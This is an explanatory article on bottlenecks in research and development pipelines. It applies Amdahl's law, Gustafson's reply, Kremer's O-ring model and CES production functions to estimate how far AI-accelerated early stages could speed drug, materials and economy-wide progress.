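# Weakest-link bottlenecks in research and development pipelines

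## What are the stages of a research pipeline, and what does it mean to speed one up?

A research and development pipeline is the ordered series of stages that a project passes through between the first idea and ordinary use. Drugs, alloys, battery materials, chemical processes and aircraft parts all go through one. The stages differ greatly in length, cost and failure rate, and one slow or unreliable stage can hold back all the others. This is an old problem in engineering and management, but it has drawn new interest now that AI can do some of the early work, such as proposing molecules or alloys, very quickly.

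### From idea to first use

A company that wanted a new steel for aircraft landing gear, resistant enough to corrosion to need no protective coating, might develop it in seven stages. The company first writes down what the steel must do (idea). Metallurgists work out, mostly on computers, which mixtures of elements might meet those requirements (design). A laboratory melts a few kilograms of each promising mixture (synthesis), and technicians stretch, crack and corrode the samples (testing). Most of the mixtures fall short, and some go back for redesign. A steelworks then tries the successful mixture in a furnace that holds tonnes, where the metal cools more slowly and its properties can change (scale-up). The steel then goes through the testing and documentation needed to show that it is fit for a safety-critical job (qualification). Finally, a manufacturer builds landing gear from the steel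 and an aircraft flies with it (first use).

A drug passes through much the same stages. The idea often starts with a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists design and make molecules that act on it, and researchers test them in cells, then in animals, then in people. The stages are less separate than with the steel. Manufacturers scale up production during the trials because the trials need doses, and the regulator judges the drug largely on evidence from those trials.

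Anyone who wants to time a pipeline needs firmer edges than these. The Materials Genome Initiative, a US federal programme launched in 2011, aimed to get new materials into use at least twice as fast, and nobody can check a claim like that without agreeing when the clock starts and stops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) divides the path into design, development, manufacturing and deployment:

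- Design starts when someone states the intent to find a material for a given use, and ends with one or more candidate compositions.
- Development starts with laboratory synthesis of the candidates, and ends with a composition and a way of making it that are ready for a factory to try.
- Manufacturing starts with trials at production scale, and ends with a settled process and a specification.
- Deployment starts when the material is commercially available, and ends when a complete product containing it goes into its first commercial application.

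Qualification is part of other stages here rather than a separate one. For the landing-gear steel, the tests that establish how much load engineers may count on it to carry would fall under manufacturing, and the demonstration of a finished part would fall under deployment.

NIST called the design stage "discovery" in an earlier draft, but renamed it after case studies of a high-strength steel, Ferrium M54, and a phone glass, Gorilla Glass 3. In both cases, the developers had used existing data to work towards a target rather than finding something by chance. NIST also treats the four stages as happening one after another, although real ones can overlap. The Materials Genome Initiative's founders had hoped for more overlap, with designers and manufacturers working at the same time, but NIST judged that actual projects are closer to sequential. Two cases are weak evidence for that, though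 the simplification makes the durations easy to add up.

Companies often end each stage with a gate, a review to decide whether the project continues. Engineers also grade how mature a project is. NASA devised technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, through 4, where a component works in the laboratory, to 9, where the whole system has worked in real operation. Manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) run from 1 to 10 and grade how ready a product is to be manufactured. At 4 a laboratory can make it, at 8 a pilot line can, and at 10 a factory produces it at full rate. NIST's design stage corresponds roughly to TRLs 1 to 3, development to 4 to 6, manufacturing to 7 and 8, and deployment to 9. None of these levels measures the time left. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* describes its levels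 as a "non-linear ordinal scale", so a project at level 5 of 10 may be far from halfway.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

People who talk about speeding up research tend to mix up four quantities. Cycle time is the calendar time one project takes to pass through a stage or the whole pipeline. Throughput is the number of projects finished per unit of time. OpenDANS's *PPC Glossary*, a set of factory definitions, counts only good parts towards throughput. The same rule makes sense for research, so a drug that fails its last trial adds nothing to throughput. Attrition is the share of projects that fail at a stage. Cost per success is the pipeline's total spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of products that reach use.

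"Cycle time" can also mean the average time between one finished unit and the next, as it does in UMass Lowell's *Process Terminology*. If a company brings out one drug a year and each takes ten years of work, its cycle time is ten years in the sense used here and one year in the other.

A small invented pipeline shows how far the four quantities can drift apart. It has three stages. Design takes one year and costs $1 million a project, and half the designs go on. Laboratory testing takes three years, costs $5 million and passes one project in five. Qualification takes four years, costs $20 million and passes half. The designers could handle 40 projects a year, but the laboratory has room to start only ten, so the company begins just 20 designs a year. Ten of them enter the laboratory, two come out, and one survives qualification. The company therefore gets one new product a year, eight years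 after the idea, for $110 million. Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Idea to use | Products a year | Ideas that fail | Cost per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 1 | 95% | $110 million |
| Design takes one month | 7 years 1 month | 1 | 95% | $110 million |
| A second laboratory | 8 years | 2 | 95% | $110 million |
| Better designs, so that two in five pass testing | 8 years | 2 | 90% | $75 million |
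| Qualification starts a year before the test results | 7 years | 1 | 95% | $150 million |

(The sums leave out interest and the price of building the second laboratory, and they assume that qualification has room to spare.)

If designers worked twelve times as fast, they would save eleven months but change nothing else, because the laboratory would still take ten projects a year. Even if the designs also became free, the cost per product would fall only to $90 million. Starting qualification early would save a year, but the company would then pay for the first year of qualification on all ten tested projects, including the eight that fail.

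The company could make better use of fast design by having its designers produce 480 designs a year and send on only the ten most promising. This would improve the designs that reach the laboratory and move the company towards the "better designs" row, which is the best in the table on cost. It works only if the designers can predict which designs the laboratory will pass.

In real pipelines, too, the slowest stage, the most expensive stage and the stage that loses the most projects can all be different. Scott, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure*, used interviews with more than 120 industry experts to estimate figures for the four NIST stages. On average, a new material took 10.2 years, and companies started 9.8 projects for each one that reached deployment. Development took longest, at 3.0 years. Manufacturing cost the most,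 about 16.5 times as much per project per year as design. Design lost the most projects. In the full version of the study, which NIST published, only 29% of projects got past design, compared with 48% for development and 72% for manufacturing. Design accounted for about a fifth of out-of-pocket spending per deployed material and about a quarter of the time.

These figures are experts' estimates, not project records, and some of the rankings are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the length of design (2.1 to 3.2 years) overlaps the one for development (2.5 to 3.6 years), so development may not be the slowest stage. The ranking by failure is firmer because its intervals do not overlap.

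Cost per success needs particular care because it depends on the other three quantities. IQVIA, which sells data and services to drug makers, shows the usual method in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*. The method starts from one approved drug and uses success rates to work backwards to the number of projects that must enter each earlier phase. It multiplies those numbers by the cost of each phase, then adds the cost of capital, which is the cost of tying money up for as long as the phases last. The result depends heavily on which of these costs a study includes. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the mean cost of a new drug at $172.7 million without failures, $515.8 million with failures, and $879.3 million with both failures and the cost of capital. Failed drugs account for about two-thirds of the $515.8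 million.

Attrition figures can also mislead, because they depend on the stage at which counting starts. According to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, a drug that enters clinical trials has less than a 10% chance of approval, and one still in preclinical research has less than 1%.

### Bottlenecks and the critical path

Broadly, a bottleneck is the stage whose capacity, duration or reliability limits the whole pipeline. Factory engineers use the word more narrowly. The Project Production Institute, which applies factory methods to large construction projects, defines the bottleneck as the station with the highest utilisation, meaning the largest share of its capacity in use. By that definition, the laboratory is the bottleneck in the invented pipeline because it is always full, even though qualification takes a year longer.

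Project schedulers look instead for the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the earliest date the project can finish. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, pairs the critical path with float, the time a step can slip before it delays the finish. Suppose that fatigue tests on the landing-gear steel take 18 months, and that a toolmaker can make the forging dies in six months while the tests run. The dies have a year of float, so finishing them in a week would not bring the first flight any closer.

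Idle time can also be on the critical path. IQVIA's research arm, the IQVIA Institute, found that the gaps between one clinical trial and the next had grown by three months. An extra three months of waiting delays a drug as much as a trial that runs three months longer.

It helps to sort bottlenecks by what is wrong with the stage, because the remedies do not carry over.

Some stages are slow regardless of resources. A two-year corrosion test takes two years however many samples or technicians the laboratory has. With stages like this, the pipeline's total time is the sum of the durations along its critical path. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the gain from speeding up one stage is limited by the share of time the other stages take. A manager can shorten the slow stage, or start it earlier and run it alongside another.

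Other stages are overloaded. Each project needs only a modest amount of time, but too many arrive, so they wait. Gershwin (2016) explains in *Manufacturing Systems Overview* that a ten-minute operation both delays the part by ten minutes and uses up ten minutes of the machine's day. Overload comes from the second effect and can be modeled as a queue. Adding usable capacity or reducing arrivals relieves it.

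Usable capacity can be well below planned capacity. In the 1990s Hewlett-Packard spent $25 million on automated assembly for ink-jet printers and expected to make about 370,000 a month, assuming that every operation would take nine seconds and that the machines would almost never stop. Gershwin recounts that data from the first two machines indicated a capacity of about 125,000. Redesigning the machines was not feasible, so engineers added a little storage space between steps, enough for about 30 minutes' worth of parts. When one machine stopped, the next did not immediately run out of parts. Without speeding up any machine, this raised capacity to more than 250,000 a month for about $1.4 million.

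Other stages are leaky, meaning that most projects fail there. A model of these stages multiplies success rates instead of adding durations. In its strict form, which economists call O-ring production, output depends on the product of every stage's quality, so one weak stage reduces the value of good work at all the others. Adding capacity at a leaky stage produces more successes, but each has the same high cost as before. Better candidates, or an earlier and cheaper test that catches the bad ones, lower that cost. NIST's interviewees said the larger benefit of computer simulation is that it gives a company more confidence, before it pays for physical tests, that a material will pass them. Outsiders often suppose that its purpose is to replace those tests.

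A single stage can have more than one of these faults. The invented laboratory is both overloaded and leaky, which is why adding a second laboratory doubled output and so did improving the designs. Only the better designs made each product cheaper, and neither change shortened the four years of qualification.

### What faster early stages might change

If AI makes the early stages of research much faster, how much sooner finished products arrive is a separate question from how much more often they arrive. The first is a matter of cycle time, while the second depends on throughput, which in turn depends on attrition and capacity.

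IQVIA (2026) reported that drug development timelines had lengthened while success rates across the industry held steady. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, gives the underlying figures for clinical development as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Because the figures vary this much from year to year, one good or bad year is weak evidence of a trend.

The most encouraging number in the same IQVIA report is that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase I, the first round of human trials, over the latest three years. IQVIA compared them with programmes at similar companies that did not use AI, and interprets the result as a possible benefit of AI. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways. Phase I also mainly checks safety, so a drug that passes it still faces harder tests of whether it works and most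 of its years in clinical trials.

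## How much can speeding one stage shorten the whole?

Speeding up one stage can save at most the time that stage used to take. Amdahl's law quantifies this limit. It is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who made the argument about computers in 1967.

### Amdahl's law

Many engineers at the time expected the next large gains in computing to come from linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967) replied that part of every job has to run in sequence, so extra processors cannot help with it. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", which organised the data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought that a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He therefore put the limit at five to seven times the original speed, however fast the rest of the calculation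 became. (Halving 40% leaves a fifth of the original work, which is where the five comes from.)

His paper contains no equations, but the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let the whole pipeline take one unit of time, and let p be the share that one stage takes. The other stages take 1 − p. If the stage becomes s times faster, it now takes p/s, and the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one:

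speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

If a ten-year project spends one year on design, p is 10%. Making design ten times faster cuts the total time to 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the original, so the project takes 9.1 years, a speed-up of 1.10. Making design instantaneous would save about five more weeks, bringing the project to nine years and the speed-up to 1.11.

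| Stage's share of total time | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

A stage's share of the total time usually matters more than how much faster the stage gets. Doubling the speed of a stage that takes 30% of the time makes the whole pipeline 1.18 times as fast, compared with 1.11 times for making a 10% stage instantaneous.

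Several writers have used this arithmetic to temper hopes for AI. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, calculates that if writing the design code takes 20% of the time needed to design a chip, and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back aviation, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project's time, so doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

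The calculations are correct, but the results depend heavily on each stage's share of the total time, and none of these shares was measured. For new materials, the experts whom NIST's contractors interviewed estimated that design takes about a quarter of the time, so speeding up design alone could make the whole process at most about 1.3 times as fast.

The maximum speedup also rises steeply once the faster part covers nearly all of the work. It is tenfold when that part covers 90%, 20-fold at 95% and 100-fold at 99%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats the decisions that need human judgment as the part that AI cannot speed up. If those decisions make up 10% of the work, the maximum speedup is tenfold, but it doubles if AI learns to make half of them. Amdahl's law is therefore a good reason to expect little from speeding up one stage, but a much weaker reason to expect little from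 AI that speeds up most stages.

### Several stages at once

When several stages speed up by different amounts, each one's share is divided by its own factor:

speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

The shares add up to 1, and an unchanged stage has a factor of 1. Economists get similar limits from production functions in which more of one input is a poor substitute for another that is lacking.

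In a survey in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), 31 PhD students in computer systems research reported spending 21.5% of their research time on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them. If AI made both ten times faster, their research would still take 62.6% of the original time, a 1.6-fold speed-up. Making both instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 1.7-fold.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, work through a hypothetical three-year project. It has 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of waiting for biology, such as cells growing. They assume that advanced AI does the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster:

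| | Before | Faster mental work only | Both faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work | 24 months | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Laboratory work | 9 months | 9 | 0.36 |
| Waiting for biology | 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 months | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Waiting as a share of the total | 8% | 25% | 83% |

The biological wait never gets longer, but its share of the total time grows tenfold as the mental work speeds up. Doubling the speed of the mental work would save a year at the start but less than four days at the end, when cutting the biological wait by a third would save a month.

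The tenfold result is optimistic. Seven of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the assumed speed-up for running experiments was too high. The 100-fold figure comes from individual tasks, such as writing an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, but the "mental work" includes getting a paper published, which is mostly waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. A reviewer who worked 100 times faster would shorten those 17 weeks by less than a day. The formula's p should therefore include only the time that the speed-up will shorten.

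Companies that want a fast pipeline end up working on every stage. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules is for AI drug design. To reach that speed, the company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

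### When stages overlap

Amdahl's formula adds up the times of stages that run one after another. When some stages run in parallel, a stage's share of the total work can be a badly misleading guide to how much time speeding it up would save.

Suppose a battery company tests sample cells for nine months while its engineers spend six months building a pilot production line. Once both are finished, starting production takes three months, so the project takes 12 months. The pilot line accounts for a third of the 18 months of work but is off the critical path, so building it faster would not shorten the project.

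Now suppose the company cuts the tests from nine months to one. The project then takes nine months instead of 12, a speed-up of only 1.33, because the pilot line still needs six months and is now on the critical path. Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of three, since the tests filled three-quarters of the original 12 months. To use the formula here, a planner has to take p as a share of the critical path and then check whether another chain of work has become the longest.

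### Fewer loops

The formula's other assumption, that each stage happens once, matters more. Researchers usually design something, make it, test it and use the results to design the next version. In drug discovery, according to *Query Matters*, a new compound takes about six reaction steps on average, and tests at a large company typically take up to a week. Even at an optimistic one step a day, each cycle takes about two weeks, not counting design time.

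Better design can reduce the number of trips. Take an invented project in which each loop has one week of design, six weeks of making and three weeks of testing. Five loops take 50 weeks:

| Change | Loops | Weeks per loop | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 50 weeks | 1 |
| Instantaneous design | 5 | 9 | 45 weeks | 1.11 |
| Better design, no faster | 2 | 10 | 20 weeks | 2.5 |
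| Better design that takes twice as long | 2 | 11 | 22 weeks | 2.3 |

Design takes only 10% of the time, so faster design can never speed up the project by more than a factor of 1.11. Better design eliminates three entire rounds, including the making and testing. The designers could spend up to 16 weeks on each of the two remaining rounds before the project took as long as it did originally.

Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this reasoning to engineered microbes. Total time is the number of loops of designing, building and testing multiplied by the time per loop. Design takes minutes or hours per loop, while building and testing take days or weeks, but poor design still lengthens the project because it adds loops.

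Beal also estimated how many loops a project needs, using bits of information. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. A microbe with five added enzymes might have 38 trillion possible arrangements of its DNA parts, or about 45 bits. The search takes nine loops if each yields five bits, or three if each yields 15. Testing ten billion arrangements at random yields only 0.0004 bits. Adding insulating DNA parts that make the order and direction of the genes irrelevant removes almost 12 bits. The estimate assumes that just one arrangement works, so real projects may need fewer loops.

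Some laboratories have tried using AI to reduce the number of experimental rounds. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes work by a team mostly at Google on aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein. The conventional method starts from a huge random collection of strands and takes 8 to 15 rounds of selection. The team instead had AI agents design about 1,000 strands a round and learn from each round's results. Over three rounds of about ten days, the share of new designs that bound thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, rose from 0% to 26% and then 42%. For myoglobin, a muscle protein, the share fell from 10% to 4%, then rose to 34%. The agents had favoured a shape that also stuck to other proteins, and they changed course after seeing the second round's data.

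Those loops would have been hard to skip. When Cutts and colleagues checked 12 computer measures against the third-round myoglobin results, ten were little or no better than chance at picking out the binders. The other two measured only how well a strand folds, without considering the protein. The wholly new thrombin designs that the team tested individually also bound weakly and would need more work. Some of the speed came from the choice of molecule. A DNA strand is ready to test once a supplier has made it, whereas a round of protein design takes three to six weeks because cells must first produce the protein.

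For some proteins, though, one loop may now be enough to get a starting point. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that the AI model Chai-2 designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. For half the targets, at least one of these antibodies worked in the first round of tests. In drug chemistry, *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* cites a project that made fewer than 80 compounds to reach a candidate for Phase II trials, at least 92% fewer than usual, but notes that this does not yet generalise.

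The apparent saving depends on the comparison. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In the median study, the software needed six times fewer experiments to reach its goal, but most studies compared it with random choice, which is easy to beat. In a simple simulated problem, human experts took 13 or 14 trials and the software took ten, a gain of about 1.3-fold. In a harder problem, 50 chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments. By the 15th, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Running fewer experiments saves calendar time only if they would have run one after another. A laboratory that could run all 14 trials at once would save materials but no time.

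The loop is one stage of a longer pipeline, so Amdahl's law applies again. If the hypothetical 50-week project is part of a ten-year programme, cutting it to 20 weeks shortens the programme to about 9.4 years.

### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that Amdahl's argument assumes the size of the job stays fixed, and people with faster computers rarely keep it fixed. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so by Amdahl's formula the machine should have been about 110 to 200 times faster than a single processor. Gustafson reported that it was 1,016 to 1,021 times faster.

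The team had got there by running larger simulations. Scientists with more computing power tend to use finer grids or more time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow. Gustafson therefore held the time fixed and asked how much more work fits into it. If p′ is the share of time that the faster part takes after the speed-up, then:

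scaled speed-up = (1 − p′) + p′ × s

Suppose that designers become ten times faster but still spend 10% of the project designing. The scaled speed-up is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, well above the 1.10 that Amdahl's formula gives with p = 10%. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are mathematically identical, as this example illustrates. At the old speed, the larger job would have taken 1.9 units of time, with design taking 1.0, or 53%. Putting p = 53% and s = 10 into Amdahl's formula also gives 1.9.

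In research, the 1.9 overstates the gain. The company has ten times as many designs, but it runs the same number of tests and finishes on the same date. More design work may not improve the designs proportionally, either. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report, points out that in many scientific calculations the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time.

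In docking, chemists calculate how well each molecule in a digital library fits a protein. They have used faster computing in Gustafson's way, to search larger libraries, now that they can choose from close to 100 billion purchasable molecules. They usually follow up only the top 0.01% or less of a library, so *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the greatest possible reduction in computation from skipping unpromising molecules at 10,000-fold or more.

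Larger libraries seem to give better starting points. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared searches of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules for ones that bind to a cannabinoid receptor. The larger search found more potent molecules, including some that switched the receptor on or off at low doses, while none from the smaller search had a measurable effect on the receptor's activity. The researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A better starting molecule shortens drug development only if it then needs fewer rounds of making and testing.

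## What happens when every stage must succeed?

Amdahl's law covers only how long a project takes when every stage eventually works. But many projects fail, and if every stage must succeed, the project's chance of success is the product of the stages' success rates, as in the O-ring model of production.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer set out this logic in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, and each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. For a research pipeline, q can be the chance that a project gets through a stage. Kremer assumes that mistakes at different tasks are independent, so expected output is proportional to the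 product of the qualities:

expected output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of eight stages succeeds 90% of the time, a project gets through all of them 43% of the time. Making one stage perfect raises that to 48%. Raising all eight to 95% gives 66%.

Part of the larger gain comes from improving more stages. Raising one stage from 90% to 95% while the others stay at 90% adds 2.4 percentage points to the overall success rate. Raising all eight adds 23 points, about 4 more than eight separate gains of 2.4 would total, because each improvement adds more when the other stages are better. The gain from improving one stage equals the rise in its success rate times the product of all the other rates. If the other seven stages each succeeded only half the time, raising the eighth from 90% to 100% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

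Kremer used this to explain why skilled people tend to work together. A firm whose staff rarely make mistakes gains more from another careful worker than a sloppy firm does, so it can offer higher pay. In a version of the model where firms can spot defects between tasks, the best workers do the last tasks, because a mistake there ruins the most valuable work.

Improving a stage with success rate q can multiply output by at most 1/q. At the success rates that NIST's contractors collected from experts, a perfect design stage would yield about 3.4 times as many new materials from the same number of starts, and a perfect manufacturing stage 1.4 times as many. These ceilings need careful interpretation because research stages also exist to reject bad projects. If a laboratory raises its pass rate by relaxing its tests, the failures happen later and cost more. A mistaken idea about what causes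 a disease can also cause failures at several stages, so the stages' success rates are not fully independent.

### How easily one input replaces another

Researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, for example by running simulations to avoid some laboratory tests. Economists describe how well this works with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

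output = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Each x is the amount of an input, such as design work or testing, and the weights a add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

When σ is zero, which economists call the Leontief case, no substitution is possible and the scarcest input sets the output. If every result needs one sample and one test, ten times as many samples give no more results without more tests. Between zero and one, substitution is weak, so extra samples help only up to a ceiling. At exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, there is no ceiling, although each further addition helps less. Above one, substitution is easy, and a firm could do without one of the inputs.

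The table takes two inputs with equal weights and shows how many times larger output becomes when one grows and the other stays the same:

| Elasticity (σ) | One input 10 times larger | One input unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

Kremer's product of qualities has an elasticity of one. It has a ceiling only because no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time.

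The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's results for a stage that takes half the time. At σ = 1/2, r is −1, and the CES function becomes:

output = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

This is Amdahl's formula for several stages, where each x is a stage's speed-up and each a is its share of the original time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also describes Amdahl's law as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds.

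The ceiling for any elasticity below one takes two more steps. Set output and all inputs to 1 at the start, and let the input with share s become x times larger. Output is then (s·x^r + 1 − s)^(1/r). Because r is negative, x^r shrinks to zero as x grows, which leaves:

ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and the ceiling is Amdahl's 1/(1 − s). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this result with s as an input's share of spending, and applies it to a case in which machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of US output. Total output would rise by less than a fifth at the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75.

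### Automating research

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, by contrast, became so efficient that it is now a tiny part of spending in rich countries. Similarly, the biological wait in Hebenstreit's hypothetical project took up a growing share of the total time as the other stages got faster.

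Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to research itself. In their model, new ideas come from many tasks with an elasticity below one, and machines do some of the tasks while researchers do the rest. The outcome depends on how automation proceeds:

- If machines take over a batch of tasks once and then stop, progress speeds up at first because researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. In the long run, growth returns to its old rate, provided that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.
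- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on an ever smaller set, and growth stays higher permanently.
- If machines take over every task, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite at a finite date.

With an elasticity of exactly one, a single batch of automation would raise growth permanently. Above one, growth would explode from capital accumulation alone, without any automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to think the elasticity is below one, but they did not estimate it for research.

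Benjamin Jones considers what would happen to a research organisation with a fixed budget if all its machines became infinitely productive. About a third of US research spending goes on things other than labour. With an elasticity of one half, Amdahl's formula gives a ceiling of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the organisation can move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to the human tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, and the rest still needed things like telescopes and buildings, the ceiling would be 1.44.

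The ceiling rises much faster when machines also take over human tasks. If infinitely productive machines did all the existing machine tasks and a quarter of what researchers do now, progress could be four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require them to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks, and if they took over 90%, progress could be 225 times as fast. On Jones's account, the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

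### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti study the US economy, including research. They assume that production consists of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, and that people or machines can do each task. Firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. Switching brings little benefit at first because the two cost about the same at that point, but the benefit grows as machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people.

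The automation figures come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far machines had taken them over by each decade. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

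They then simulate the future, assuming that ideas get harder to find and that research automates at the same pace as the rest of the economy. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

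The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' estimated lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, expects faster growth than the economists do because it expects earlier automation. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses.

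### Why gains can arrive in jumps

Two recent papers examine what happens to a job or a business process when AI takes over some of its steps. Both are about work in general, not research.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) extend Kremer's model, in which task qualities multiply, by giving the worker a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and quality is proportional to time, reaching 50% at ten hours. Output is 0.5⁴, or 6.3% of the maximum. If a machine takes over one task and does it at 30% quality, the worker has over 13 hours for each of the other three and reaches 67% quality on them. Output rises to 8.9%, even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was.

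When every stage must succeed, automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even when machines improve gradually. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks left to them become more valuable.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of the steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last output. Checking a long chain therefore takes the same effort as checking a short one, although a long chain is more likely to contain a mistake.

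Suppose that three steps each take 30 minutes by hand, that checking takes 45 minutes, and that AI redoes the whole chain after a mistake, at no cost in time. Using AI for a single step never pays, even if the AI is perfect, because checking takes longer than doing the step. AI pays only as a chain of all three until it is quite reliable:

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Average checking time for the chain | Time by hand |
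|---|---|---|
| 70% | 131 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 80% | 88 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 90% | 62 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 100% | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |

Improving the AI from 70% to 79% saves no time, because the worker still does everything by hand, but improving it from 80% to 90% saves 26 minutes. If a person had to do the middle step, AI would never be worth using for the other two.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. They took the order of the steps from a guide to business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. People were also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when AI did the neighbouring ones. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered.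 These findings are correlations and do not show how much time or money anyone saved.

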